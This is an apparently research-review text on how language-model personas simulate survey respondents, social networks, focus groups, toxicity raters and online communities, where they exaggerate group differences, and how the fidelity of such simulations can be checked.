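In 2019, 526 American voters took part in America in One Room, where they read balanced briefings, talked in moderated groups and heard from competing experts. They answered the same survey before and after the event. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) gave models personas based on these voters and had them answer survey questions before and after reading the briefings. The table shows the average change on five questions about the opposing party, scored from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more hostility.

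| | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile, DeepSeek's barely changed, and the other three models' personas softened five to seven times as much as people did. A government that relied on GPT-5.1 might conclude that bringing voters together makes them angrier, while using Gemini might lead it to overestimate how much a short briefing would soften them.

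Wali and Tayyab call the underlying problem "self-sycophancy", meaning a model conforms to its own stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from the briefing. Their follow-up tests also suggest other causes. When they replaced the briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, the personas of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini became 0.75 points less hostile. So more than half of Gemini's original change may have had nothing to do with the briefings' arguments.

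The wording of the questions probably contributed too. The survey asked about "those people" without naming a party, and participants understood the reference from context. When the researchers named the opposing party, Gemini's change shrank to −0.34, fairly close to the human result, while GPT-5.1 still changed in the wrong direction (+0.24). This version left out independents, so the figures aren't fully comparable with those in the table.

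The researchers also showed the agents one another's responses. GPT-5.1's error shrank from +0.50 to +0.17, and it moved in the wrong direction on one of the five questions, down from four. But Gemini's personas softened 18 times as much as people did, up from 6.5 times. None of the simulations included the expert sessions or moderated conversations that the real participants experienced. This may explain part of the difference between models and people, but not why the models differed so much from each other.

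### Who talks to whom

The agents' connections determine whose arguments they see. In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure*, Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues (2026) had five models choose friends for 100 personas based on American survey respondents. The respondents had reported on a scale from 1 to 5 how many of their friends or family were Democrats and how many were Republicans. The researchers converted each persona's simulated friendships to the same scale.

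Two Llama models and the larger Qwen model separated the parties too sharply, giving personas too many friends from their own party and too few from the other. Some of these errors exceeded one point for Llama 3.1 70B. Mistral 7B and the smaller Qwen model instead gave nearly everyone, including Republicans, too few Republican friends.

A realistic overall network didn't guarantee realistic friendships. Of 1,000 networks, 332 had plausible values on five structural measures, such as the average number of friends and how tightly friends clustered. Even among these 332, networks with similar overall political sorting could give the same persona different mixes of Democratic and Republican friends. Asking a model about one possible friendship at a time almost never produced a plausible structure, but for several models it brought the mix of parties among friends closer to the survey results.

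The survey is an imperfect standard because it counts family members, whom people don't choose. Real people also make friends among those they meet, while the personas chose from a national sample. Both differences could make real social circles more politically mixed than the simulated ones, so the models may exaggerate partisanship less than the comparison suggests. The models are also fairly old and mostly small. But anyone using a simulated network like this to study polarization would start with more polarization than people report.

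### Characters that fade

Agents in long simulations can also lose the traits they started with. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with ADHD who told a friend about their school day. The researchers generated 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. After every four turns, judge models rated the student on 18 symptoms, such as distractibility.

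The researchers compared several ways to slow drift from the assigned persona. Repeating the full persona during the conversation reduced the rate of drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. The most effective method, which reduced drift by 87%, used another model to compare the student's recent symptoms with those at the start and write specific instructions for the next reply.

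The 87% figure is probably too high, because the model writing the instructions was given ratings from the same judges who scored the result, so its instructions could specify exactly which symptoms to show. The target was also the simulated student's own behavior in the first four turns rather than that of real students with ADHD, so a perfect correction would preserve any caricature present at the start. Some of the measured drift could also be realistic, since a real student might show fewer symptoms as the conversation went on.

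### Simulated focus groups

Political parties use focus groups to hear voters discuss an issue, and simulated ones are faster and cheaper. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) proposes conditions for using simulated groups. The conditions depend on what the party wants to learn, how much damage a wrong answer could do, and how well the simulation is grounded in data from real people.

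| Purpose | Consequences of an error | Minimum condition |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how voters form their views together | Any | A group of real people led by a human, with AI only assisting |
| Compare messages or scenarios | Limited to internal brainstorming | Prompted personas, with or without data from real voters |
| Compare messages or scenarios | Real but limited and reversible | Personas based on real data, with a round of human feedback to correct them |
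| Compare messages or scenarios | Widespread or costly | Personas corrected with human feedback, then real groups or experiments before the party acts |

A party with three possible slogans could therefore use personas to drop the weakest before testing the others on real voters, but not to find out why voters had stopped trusting it. Claudio Novelli, interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), said that decisions such as joining an alliance are too risky to base on simulated voters. He also said that language models imitate average behavior well but miss outliers, who can change other people's minds.

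The matrix's rules rest on reasoning, and the paper doesn't test whether parties that follow them make better decisions. The ban on replacing real discussion fits the evidence from America in One Room. The permission to compare messages is more doubtful, because Chen and colleagues found that models often misidentified which group was most in favor of something. If a model ranked slogans equally badly, a party could discard the best one before any voter heard it. Novelli and colleagues also warn that a faction within a party could keep running cheap simulations until one supports its position.

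### Personas that judge harm

Content moderation depends on deciding which posts are harmful, and people disagree about that. A platform that wants to know how women or Muslims see a comment may struggle to recruit enough of them, so some researchers ask a model to answer in their place. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) prompts a model to rate toxicity from 1 to 5 as a rater with particular demographics. If the text strongly supports an extreme reaction, the model should "confidently select a 1 or a 5 without hesitation". The sample answer calls a comment harmful because it targets "individuals of my demographic". Such a prompt seems likely to encourage exaggeration, since it invites extreme ratings and gives the model an example that mentions identity.

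Instead of playing one member of a group, a model can estimate how the whole group would react. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, tested this on 120 online comments. For each comment, at least 50 people from the relevant group had said whether they found it toxic. Models and other people then estimated what percentage of the group would find it toxic. For women, a single estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. The models' estimates were also more accurate than those of individual people, even people who belonged to the group.

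This result favors the models, but three to five raters are a low standard. If 60% of a group finds a comment toxic, the share among four randomly chosen members will typically be off by about 25 percentage points. The models also estimated only the average, so a platform would still not know which members objected or why.

Models were less accurate for some of the people whom moderation most needs to protect. On a separate set of chatbot conversations, GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, made larger errors as the target group became more specific, and its errors were generally larger for less common racial groups. Noise in the human ratings may explain part of this, because dividing about a hundred raters by several traits leaves few people in each group. But people did better than most models at identifying which comments men and nonbinary people would see differently. Reasoning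 at length often made the models' estimates worse, as they began to apply a general definition of toxicity instead of estimating how people would react.

*Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) reports that a model's hate speech judgments also vary with the personality type in its prompt. A platform could check its personas' judgments against *ModelCitizens* (2025), a collection of 40,000 human toxicity ratings, half from members of the group a post targets and half from outsiders. It should count missed abuse and wrongly flagged posts separately, as *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) proposes, because the first error hurts the target of a post and the second hurts its author.

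These experiments show errors in the ratings. We can reasonably infer that the errors would lead a platform to remove the wrong posts, but the experiments didn't test the ratings in a working moderation system.

### Trying out rules on a simulated platform

A platform could use a simulated community to test the effects of hiding certain posts, limiting how often people can post or changing the order of the feed. Tomašević and colleagues checked unusually thoroughly how closely such a community resembles the real one. They ran their Voat simulation 30 times, for 30 simulated days each, and compared it with 30 separate 30-day periods on the real forum.

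| Average per 30 days | Simulated forum | Real forum |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 610 | 591 |
| Opening posts | 593 | 569 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Toxicity of opening posts (0 to 1) | 0.116 | 0.031 |
| Toxicity of comments (0 to 1) | 0.161 | about 0.20 |
| Share of opening posts by the top 1% of users (median) | 5.1% | 30.4% |

The numbers of users and opening posts matched those of the real forum well, though this is less impressive because the researchers had set the simulation's activity levels using other samples from the same forum. The simulated members put too much of their hostility in opening posts and replied too mildly, while real members were hostile mostly in the comments.

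A moderator who relied on the simulation could misjudge which rules would work. Multiplying the average toxicity scores by the number of posts suggests that opening posts contain about a third of the simulated forum's toxicity but only about a tenth of the real forum's, so a rule that screens only opening posts would look roughly three times as useful in the simulation. A limit on how often people can post would probably look less useful than it is, because the simulation has no equivalent of the few users who dominate the real forum.

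The choice of personas can also affect toxicity more than a rule does. In a separate ten-day test, giving the agents neutral personas reduced average toxicity by 46.7%. So if a new rule reduced toxicity by 10% in such a simulation, a moderator would have little reason to trust that figure.

*LiveSim* (Xu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with ByteDance, simulates the audience of live video streams so that a platform can test measures against fraud. The researchers built the simulated viewers from the activity logs of 1,963 real users. Their best version predicted a viewer's exact next action 52% of the time, compared with 15% for random choices. A small Qwen model reached 54%, but partly by predicting generic comments so often that it distorted the overall mix of actions.

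In this test, the simulated viewer always reacted to real events. After each prediction, the researchers added the viewer's real action to the record, so one mistake couldn't lead to another. When the platform tries out a measure against fraud, the simulated viewers react to invented actions by the streamer and each other, so mistakes can spread. Good predictions of single actions therefore don't show that the simulation will predict the measure's effect.

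The Voat comparison shows that a simulation can put toxicity in the wrong places. The harm to a real community is inferred, because the researchers didn't apply the same rule in both the simulated and the real forum. Doing so would be the most direct test, and platforms could run it using rule changes they have already made.

### Synthetic abuse as training data

Developers also have models write abusive posts to train the classifiers that detect abuse, because real examples can be hard to collect and unpleasant to label. Hartvigsen and colleagues used GPT-3 to create *ToxiGen* (2022), a large collection of toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups. Training a classifier on ToxiGen substantially improved its performance on human-written text.

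But synthetic abuse can also change what a classifier learns. Casula and colleagues compared real and synthetic examples in *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection* (2024). Training on rewritten versions of real posts could make classifiers more robust on unfamiliar data. But the rewritten posts had a very different proportion of hateful content and mentioned specific identity groups much less often, so a classifier trained on them would have fewer examples of the abuse those groups receive.

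A simulated community with the wrong proportion of toxic posts can mislead a developer even if the toxicity detector works as expected. In an invented example, a detector catches 80% of toxic posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The developer tests it on a simulated community where 15% of posts are toxic, but the real share is 5%, close to the share among real replies on X in Nudo and colleagues' study.

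| Per 10,000 posts | Simulated community | Real community |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts | 1,500 | 500 |
| Toxic posts flagged | 1,200 | 400 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 425 | 475 |
| Share of flags that are right | 74% | 46% |

The developer expects about three in four flags to be right, but on the real platform more than half are wrong. If the platform removes flagged posts automatically, most of the people it punishes have done nothing wrong. If human moderators check the flags first, they spend more than half their time on harmless posts. A simulation with too little toxicity would make the developer underestimate how often the flags are right, and the developer might reject a useful detector.

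The developer can correct this error by labeling a random sample of real posts to find the true share. It's harder to correct a detector that has learned the wrong signs of abuse. If simulated abusers mention their targets' identity in nearly every post, the detector may treat the identity as a warning sign. Suppose it then wrongly flags 10% of the harmless posts by members of one group, instead of 5%. With the same 5% of toxic posts and the same 80% catch rate, only 30% of the flags on that group's posts would be right. Neither Hartvigsen's nor Casula's team measured this harm, which is an inference from how models exaggerate identity.

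## Why simulations exaggerate, and attempts to correct it

Exaggeration could come from the text a model was first trained on, the later training that turned it into an assistant, the wording of the persona prompt, or what the prompt leaves out. Each cause would need a different remedy. Researchers have tested some of these explanations by changing the suspected cause and checking whether the exaggeration changed too, but others are still supported mostly by argument.

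### Words that carry too much weight

Nudo and colleagues blamed the partisanship of their simulated X users on the weight of slogans and party labels. A model that has learned how well the word "Republican" predicts what a political post says may give that word more weight than everything else in a persona.

Some traits seem to have more influence than others. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that political identity and income often made different personas become similar, while education in opinion surveys and gender in moral dilemmas did not. Wali and Tayyab found a related pattern in GPT-5.1's reactions to balanced briefings. Its personas moved in the opposite direction from people on four of the five questions about the other party, but on only 12 of the 47 policy questions.

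A party label can't fully explain that result, though, because GPT-5.1's independents, who had no party to defend, became more hostile (+0.69) than its Democrats (+0.37) or Republicans (+0.41). None of these studies tested the explanation directly by retraining a model on text with the labels removed.

### Training a model to be an assistant

Companies build a chatbot by first training a base model to continue any text, then training it further on example answers and on ratings of which answers people prefer. Developers of some open-weight models publish both versions, so researchers can compare them.

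*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three such pairs on 59 economic questions from a Pew survey. Each model answered in its own words as a member of one of six groups, such as Democrats or Protestants, and another model sorted the answers into the survey's options. The researchers measured the distance between each pair of groups as the share of answers that would have to change to make the two groups' percentages identical. The base models shrank these distances to about 70% of their real size, while the assistants roughly doubled them.

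This is the best evidence that assistant training causes exaggeration. The training may do so partly by making members of each group answer more alike, which can turn a mild difference between groups into a complete split. The assistants' answers were 8 to 14 times as similar in wording as the base models' answers, even at a high temperature. The comparison is imperfect because the base models continued an interview, while the assistants followed an instruction to play a participant.

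Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, followed one model through its training. Versions of Llama 3.1 70B answered six questions from the World Values Survey as people from 12 countries. The base model's answers varied too much, with 1.22 times the human standard deviation. After training on example answers, the ratio fell to 0.59, while accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. The ratio rose to 0.64 after training on preferences and was 0.60 at the end of training.

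The training step that narrows the answers may differ between models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traces three versions of Olmo 3 and finds that the effects of the same training method depend on the data. Preference ratings are a plausible cause in some models, because raters tend to favor conventional answers even when the alternatives are equally correct. But in Ziaei's model, most of the variety had disappeared before training on preference ratings.

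Assistant training may also help explain why some larger models produced more stereotyped personas than smaller ones. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), assistants wrote less varied stories than their base models, and the larger assistants' stories varied least with most prompting methods.

In *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) argues that many reported failures come from asking an assistant to play a person, and that researchers should use base models instead. But base models also have serious weaknesses. Ziaei's base model was right 50.3% of the time, less than the 52.6% it would have scored by always guessing the most common answer to each question. On Grief-Albert and colleagues' measure of distance, base models did better than a guess of equal percentages for every option in only 11 of 21 comparisons. Assistants were generally better when the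 researchers asked them to estimate a group's percentages. *SimBench* (2025) finds that base models tend to be more accurate on questions that divide people, and assistants on questions where people mostly agree. Companies rarely release the base versions of their strongest models, so outside researchers usually can't check whether the same pattern holds for those models.

### Text written by outsiders

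Most online text doesn't state its author's race, gender or disability. When a text does mention a group, an outsider may well have written it. Wang and colleagues argue that a model told to speak as a blind person will therefore draw on what sighted people write about blindness.

They tested this with 3,200 participants and four models from 2023. Some participants answered questions about their own lives and opinions, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then used six measures to check which set of answers each model's answers resembled more. When asked what it is like to have a given identity in America, the models gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. On political questions, the pattern held in 32 of 48 comparisons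 for nonbinary people but only 15 for White people. It didn't appear when the task was to judge whether a comment was toxic.

The results fit the explanation but don't establish it. The human imitators and the models were both asked to write as someone else, and anyone asked to write as a blind person is likely to mention blindness, so the resemblance could come from the task instead of the training text. Training a model on text labeled with its writers' identities would separate these two causes, but Wang and colleagues didn't do this.

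They also argue that flattening follows from the way models learn to predict text, because training rewards the likeliest continuation. This part of the argument is weaker. If 70% of people answer "yes", a model gets the best score in training by giving "yes" a probability of 70%, not 100%. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, turn this point into a theorem. They measure variety by the collision probability *C*, the chance that two random answers to the same question match. For 70% "yes" and 30% "no", it is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If *p* is the human distribution of answers and *q* is the model's, then

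|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q),

where KL measures how much worse the model predicts the human answers than the true percentages would. As the predictions approach the best possible, the model's variety must approach the human level. A model that has seen too little data can still be off, but it may vary too much as well as too little. Ziaei's base model, which varied too much, is consistent with this.

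### Naming the identity

Putting an identity in the prompt may suggest that the answer should be about that identity. Anthis and colleagues point out that explicit demographics can steer a model toward text about those demographics, such as a blog post on race or gender. An assistant may also treat the prompt as a request for the group's most typical member.

The wording of the prompt causes some of the caricature. Lutz and colleagues compared prompts that stated a persona's group explicitly with prompts that implied it through a name such as "Ms. Garcia". They also compared direct instructions with facts given as interview answers. In all five models, names and the interview format reduced the number of words that set a group's self-descriptions apart. Wang and colleagues also found that names usually brought simulated Black men and women closer to what Black participants had written, though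 names helped less with White personas.

Names may work partly by giving the model less information. Some models assumed that people with last names common among Black Americans lived in France. Names also didn't make survey answers more accurate in OLMo-2-7B, the model that matched human opinions best. Its average distance from the human answers was 0.14 with either names or a direct description, and 0.12 when the identity was stated explicitly in interview form. Random answers had a distance of 0.25.

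### What a short persona leaves out

People with the same demographics often disagree. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the traits usually listed in personas explained less than 10% of the variation in how people labeled texts. A model given only a person's age, race and party can't identify which Republicans want stricter climate rules. It can choose some at random each time it answers, or give every Republican the typical Republican view.

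Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, tested this explanation by supplying the missing differences. They started from political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 argument that most people form their opinions issue by issue, and that only those who follow politics closely hold views that fit a consistent ideology.

The researchers gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three American surveys, but tested GPT-6.1-Sol only on the first. That survey asked 622 people 14 questions about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes, and most answered again ten days later. The table shows each result divided by the human value, so 1 is a perfect match.

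| | Two human samples | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between opinions on unrelated issues | 0.98–1.08 | 1.6–2.4 | 2.0–3.2 | 4.6 |
| Gap between the parties | 0.98–1.09 | 1.4–1.8 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.2 |
| Spread of answers within a party | 1.00–1.04 | 0.83–0.91 | 0.56–0.63 | 0.41 |
| Share of variance that party explains | 1.01–1.20 | 2.5–3.2 | 3.2–4.3 | 7.6 |

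All three models simulated a public of ideologues, and the frontier model, GPT-6.1-Sol, was the most extreme on every measure. This may be partly because it answered all 14 questions at once and could keep its answers consistent, while the other models answered each question separately.

### Why adding randomness doesn't solve the problem

The researchers tried common remedies: raising the temperature, telling the model that real people hold mixed views, and adding life stories. On Qwen, these often lowered the correlations between issues, but mainly because the simulated people answered inconsistently.

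Random answers weaken any correlation. If two opinions have a correlation of *r* when everyone answers consistently, then

observed correlation = r × √(reliability of the first answer × reliability of the second).

Suppose opinions on climate and veterans' care have a correlation of 0.60 among simulated people and 0.30 among real people. Adding noise until each answer has a test-retest reliability of 0.5 lowers the simulated correlation to 0.30. This matches the real public, but the simulated people now often give different answers when asked the same question again.

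In the first survey, Qwen's personas with these remedies had 33% to 59% of the test-retest reliability of real people. Its plain demographic personas were also unstable, at 52%. Over ten days, 8.1% of people's answers crossed the scale's midpoint, compared with 14.9% to 18.1% of the simulated answers. A company that surveyed this simulated public before and after an advertising campaign would see changes of opinion that the campaign hadn't caused.

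When Bang and colleagues forced the personas to answer more consistently, the excess correlations between their opinions returned. Gemma's personas were mostly stable from the start, and most of the remedies left their opinions too strongly correlated.

The instruction about mixed views narrowed the gap between the parties, but it also reduced the variety within each party in every test. The models probably made all the partisans more moderate in the same way. On one question, whether an atheist should be allowed to teach, Gemma gave the same answer for every persona.

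Raising the temperature can also fail by changing the answers too little. Ziaei raised it from 0 to 1 in a version of the 70B model trained on survey answers, and only 3.7% of the answers changed. When Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.4, it began to produce nonsense, but its answers still covered a narrower range of views than people's did.

### Giving personas stable differences

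Bang and colleagues' remedy, Latent-Predisposition Personas (LPP), gives each simulated person lasting quirks. A standard prompt would describe an invented persona named Carol only as a 58-year-old white woman with a high school education who is a conservative Republican.

LPP first draws Carol's level of political engagement at random, with a 25% chance of high, 35% of medium and 40% of low. She gets low, so the prompt describes her as someone who rarely follows politics and judges each issue separately. LPP then draws how important six values are to her, including tradition, security and personal success.

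Next, the method sets where Carol departs from her party. For each issue, it draws a random number from a bell curve and turns that number into a phrase. Highly engaged personas get no departures. Those with medium engagement match their party's usual view on 48% of issues, and those with low engagement on 19%. Carol is much more liberal than similar Republicans on climate, slightly more conservative on taxes, and typical on veterans' care. These departures stay in her prompt for every question, so that her positions don't change from one question to the next.

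The model then gives a probability for each possible answer. Suppose it gives 50%, 30% and 20% to three answers about a climate rule. If Carol were asked twice, her answers would match only 38% of the time. LPP "sharpens" the probabilities by raising each to the power of 1/0.15, or about 6.7, and rescaling them to add up to 100%. The probabilities become roughly 97%, 3% and less than 1%, and her two answers would now match 93% of the time.

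Finally, LPP calibrates the whole simulated public to real survey totals. If 80% of simulated Republicans but only 60% of real ones strongly oppose the rule, it moves a quarter of the "strongly oppose" probability to less extreme answers. It does the same for Democrats and independents. This step largely preserves the order of the personas, so Carol remains more liberal on climate than most of her party.

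Carol's views on climate come from a random draw, not a real person's answers, so the method can produce a realistic mix of Republicans but can't identify which real Republicans are liberal on climate.

### How well the remedy works

The researchers gave the competing methods the same calibration and compared them at 90% of human reliability, so none could gain by answering randomly. Their error score is the square root of the summed squared differences between simulated and human correlations over all pairs of questions. The table converts this score to a typical error per pair.

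| Survey | Model | LPP | Best alternative | Two human samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five policy issues | Qwen | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Five policy issues | Gemma | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| General Social Survey | Qwen | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| General Social Survey | Gemma | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Federal spending | Qwen | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Federal spending | Gemma | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

LPP had the lowest error in all six cases, though its lead on the spending survey was small enough to be due to chance. It closed about a fifth to two-thirds of the gap in error between the best alternative and a second human sample.

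Further tests on the first survey support the idea that missing traits cause some of the exaggeration. When the researchers replaced political details like Carol's with hobbies and daily routines, Qwen's error rose from 1.68 to 2.10 on the original scale, so a longer prompt alone wasn't enough. Removing only the departures from the party line raised Qwen's error to 1.85 and Gemma's from 1.84 to 2.36. The other details mattered less. Gemma did slightly better without the values, and both models did slightly better on this survey when engagement didn't affect how often personas departed from their party.

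Several errors remain:

- **Party differences.** Calibrating each party separately removes the excess gap automatically, using real data. When the researchers calibrated only to overall totals, LPP still made the gap slightly too large on the first survey, but shrank it to between 65% and 83% of its real size on the other two.
- **Stability.** Gemma's LPP personas were too consistent. Only 0.4% of their answers crossed the midpoint, compared with 8.1% of people's.
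- **Frontier models.** GPT-6.1-Sol applied each departure to every question on an issue, which made opinions within an issue about twice as correlated as they should be. With calibration by party, simply telling it that people hold mixed views gave a lower error (1.91 versus 2.22). Sharpening wasn't available, because the researchers had no access to its probabilities.
- **Unlisted issues.** When the prompt gave departures for only three of the five issues, opinions on the other two remained about as strongly tied to the rest as before.
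- **Reactions to news.** Reading a slanted news item shifted people's views on its topic by 0.10 standard deviations. It shifted Qwen's plain personas by 0.64 and its LPP personas by 0.39 to 0.48.

LPP's calibration requires real answers to the same questions, preferably broken down by party, so LPP can't replace a first survey on a new subject. It could help a researcher who can get the published totals but not the individual answers behind them.

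### What other remedies fix and what they need

| Remedy | What it may improve | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Variety and the size of group differences | Access to a base model |
| Names or an interview format | Stereotyped wording | No extra data |
| Backstories | Differences between individuals | Interviews, or life stories written by a model |
| Fine-tuning | Accuracy, and in some cases variety | Thousands of real survey answers |
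| Selected attributes | Relevance of the persona to the question | A survey that links attributes to similar questions |
| LPP | Links between opinions, and their stability | Survey totals and a list of issues |

Backstories are the most natural way to fill in what a short persona omits, but even real detail has a mixed record. Past posts made most simulated X users more partisan, and hundreds of survey answers barely improved the accuracy of digital twins. Detail written by a model adds another risk. If a model invents a biography for a Republican nurse, it relies on the same associations that would have shaped her answers anyway, and the next prompt presents those guesses as facts. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* tested generated personas in presidential election forecasts and general opinion surveys of Americans, and found systematic biases that could move the results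 far from the real ones. Jonaitis and colleagues' House election forecast also overshot the polls when they added invented biographies and other context. LPP's details are invented too, but fixed probabilities determine them, so the model cannot default to typical ones.

Kang's method, Anthology, is meant to avoid the problem by having a base model answer an open request such as "Tell me about yourself" many times, then matching the life stories it writes to the demographics of real respondents. Kang reports that base models given these stories came closer to the answers in Pew surveys than they did with earlier kinds of persona, including for underrepresented groups. Bang and colleagues got weaker results from Anthology, but they had to use assistants, which at first described themselves as AI, so their test is weak evidence of how well the method works with a base model.

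Fine-tuning a model on survey answers can make its predictions more accurate but less varied. Ziaei trained a 70-billion-parameter assistant on 100,000 answers to 15 questions and tested it on six other questions. Accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, but the spread of answers fell from 64% to 50% of the human level. The model kept 70% to 87% of the human spread in the wealthy Western countries but only 11% in Nigeria. In a separate test, mixing in answers from a model without this training raised Nigeria's figure to only 36%.

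Skobelev and colleagues instead found that enough fine-tuning brought the variety of answers from four small models close to the human level on three surveys. Before fine-tuning, for three of the models, two answers from the same model were typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as likely to match as two human answers.

The training method may explain much of the difference. Skobelev and colleagues trained their models to predict the answers people gave, which rewards learning the full range. Ziaei's 70B model was trained to prefer one answer in each pair, which can push a model toward a single choice. Training a smaller model to predict the answers directly reduced its spread only slightly, from 73% to 68%. The two studies also measured different things. A model that answers "yes" 30% of the time when people do so 70% of the time has exactly the right collision probability, even though it reverses the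 majority opinion.

Choosing a few relevant attributes to include in the prompt takes fewer resources than fine-tuning. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) compares combinations of traits on five tasks, such as judging how polite or offensive a text is. The models' judgments matched people's most closely when the prompt included a few informative traits, and less closely when it included every trait. The best combination varied by model and task, and sometimes no combination did better than a prompt without demographics. Fröhling and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which prompting with a person's three most relevant past opinions worked as well as prompting with their demographics, ideology and 16 randomly chosen opinions together.

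A researcher who wants to predict views on a new tax might therefore include a person's opinion of government spending and leave out race and hometown. To know which attributes are informative, the researcher needs a survey that asked the same people about both the attributes and a similar tax. Even then, attributes that work well with one model may not work well with another.

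## How to check a simulation's fidelity

Since none of these remedies works everywhere, anyone who relies on a simulation has to check it for the purpose at hand. The check has five steps:

1. State what the simulation is for and which properties it therefore has to get right.
2. Collect human answers that the model can't have seen in training.
3. Compare the simulation with simple predictors that use no language model, and with a second sample of people.
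4. Test averages, spread, gaps between groups, correlations and retest consistency separately.
5. Repeat the tests with other prompts and models.

### What the simulation is for

Suppose a city wants to know whether residents support a new tram line. An error of a few points won't matter if the city only needs to know whether a clear majority is in favor, but even an accurate total won't show which neighborhoods object.

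| Use | What has to match the human data |
|---|---|
| Estimating overall support | The average |
| Finding objections that few people have | The spread of answers within groups |
| Choosing which group to address | The gaps between groups |
| Planning the size of an experiment | The size of the effect and the spread of answers |
| Studying how opinions go together | The correlations between answers |
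| Measuring the effect of a campaign | Consistency when nothing has changed |

Conversations and free text need their own measures, such as the User-Sim Index for simulated customers, or the caricature score if researchers also apply it to text by real people. The city should also decide in advance how large an error it can accept, because otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever error it finds.

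### Human answers the model hasn't seen

The safest test is a new survey, with the simulated answers finalized before the human ones arrive, as in Verasight's Senate forecasts. A simulation may match a published survey because the model memorized the results.

An old survey also works if nobody has published it. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used their group's unreleased 2010 data on how 52 young Koreans shopped for instant noodles. However, a model trained on recent text may simulate today's shoppers rather than those surveyed.

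Researchers who have to use published material can at least test whether a model has memorized it. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer a 68-item questionnaire about work in the role of 100 Lithuanian employees from a sample of 263. They also asked each model to recite the items. Even the model with the best recall came close to the real wording only 4.7% of the time, 22 models never did, and recall had no relationship with how well a model simulated the employees. Word-for-word memory is therefore an unlikely explanation for the results. But a model could still have learned the published findings, such as that engaged employees rate their own work more highly, without memorizing any of the items.

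A fidelity check also depends on the quality of the human sample. Recht asks which is right when a silicon sample and an online panel disagree. If the panel attracts unusual people, a simulation could match it closely and still misrepresent the public. Researchers who use some of the human answers to choose a prompt also need different answers for the final test, because a prompt chosen to fit one set will look better on that set than it really is.

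### Simple predictors and a second human sample

*SimBench*, a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, builds a comparison with a crude guess into its scale. It tests 45 models on 20 datasets, with participants from more than 130 countries, and has each model predict what percentage of a population chose each answer. Its score is

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / distance of equal percentages from people).

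The distance is again the share of answers that would have to change for the percentages to match, so if 70% of people say yes and 30% say no, a guess of 50% for each is off by 20 points. A model that estimates 62% yes is off by 8 points, so it scores 100 × (1 − 8/20) = 60. (The benchmark actually divides by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the score would break down on questions that split people evenly.)

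The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Claude scored 67 on a set of American opinion surveys, 5.5 on choices between gambles, and −38 on one set of moral dilemmas. Scores also fell when the models had to predict the answers of a particular group instead of the whole population. The researchers tested this on questions they had picked because groups differ most on them. The drop averaged 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice and 1.2 points for groups defined by gender. Larger models generally scored higher, but letting a model reason for longer didn't help.

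Equal percentages are an easy baseline to beat, because anyone who knows a little about public opinion can do better. Some scales make it even easier to score well. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 30 findings about online security and privacy, and the models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100. On the 11 tests of behavior, though, a simulation that shows no effect scores 50. Above that, the score rises with the size of the simulated effect, regardless of the size of the human effect, so a developer who used this scale to choose a simulation would favor ones that exaggerate. By the published formula, a score above 95, which some simulations reached, requires a behavior to be more than 63 times as common in one condition as in the other.

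Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used a much stronger baseline, a statistical method called a Gaussian copula. It records how often people choose each answer and which answers go together, then generates artificial respondents with the same patterns. It uses no information about what the questions mean. The researchers combined five comparisons with the human data, including the distribution of answers and the correlations between them, into a score from 0 to 1. The best language model scored about the same as a copula fitted to employees outside the simulated 100.

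The other reference point is a second sample of people. If half of a population supports the tram, two random samples of 100 residents will typically differ by about 7 percentage points. A simulation that differs from a survey of 100 people by 5 points is therefore as close to it as we could expect a second survey of the same size to be.

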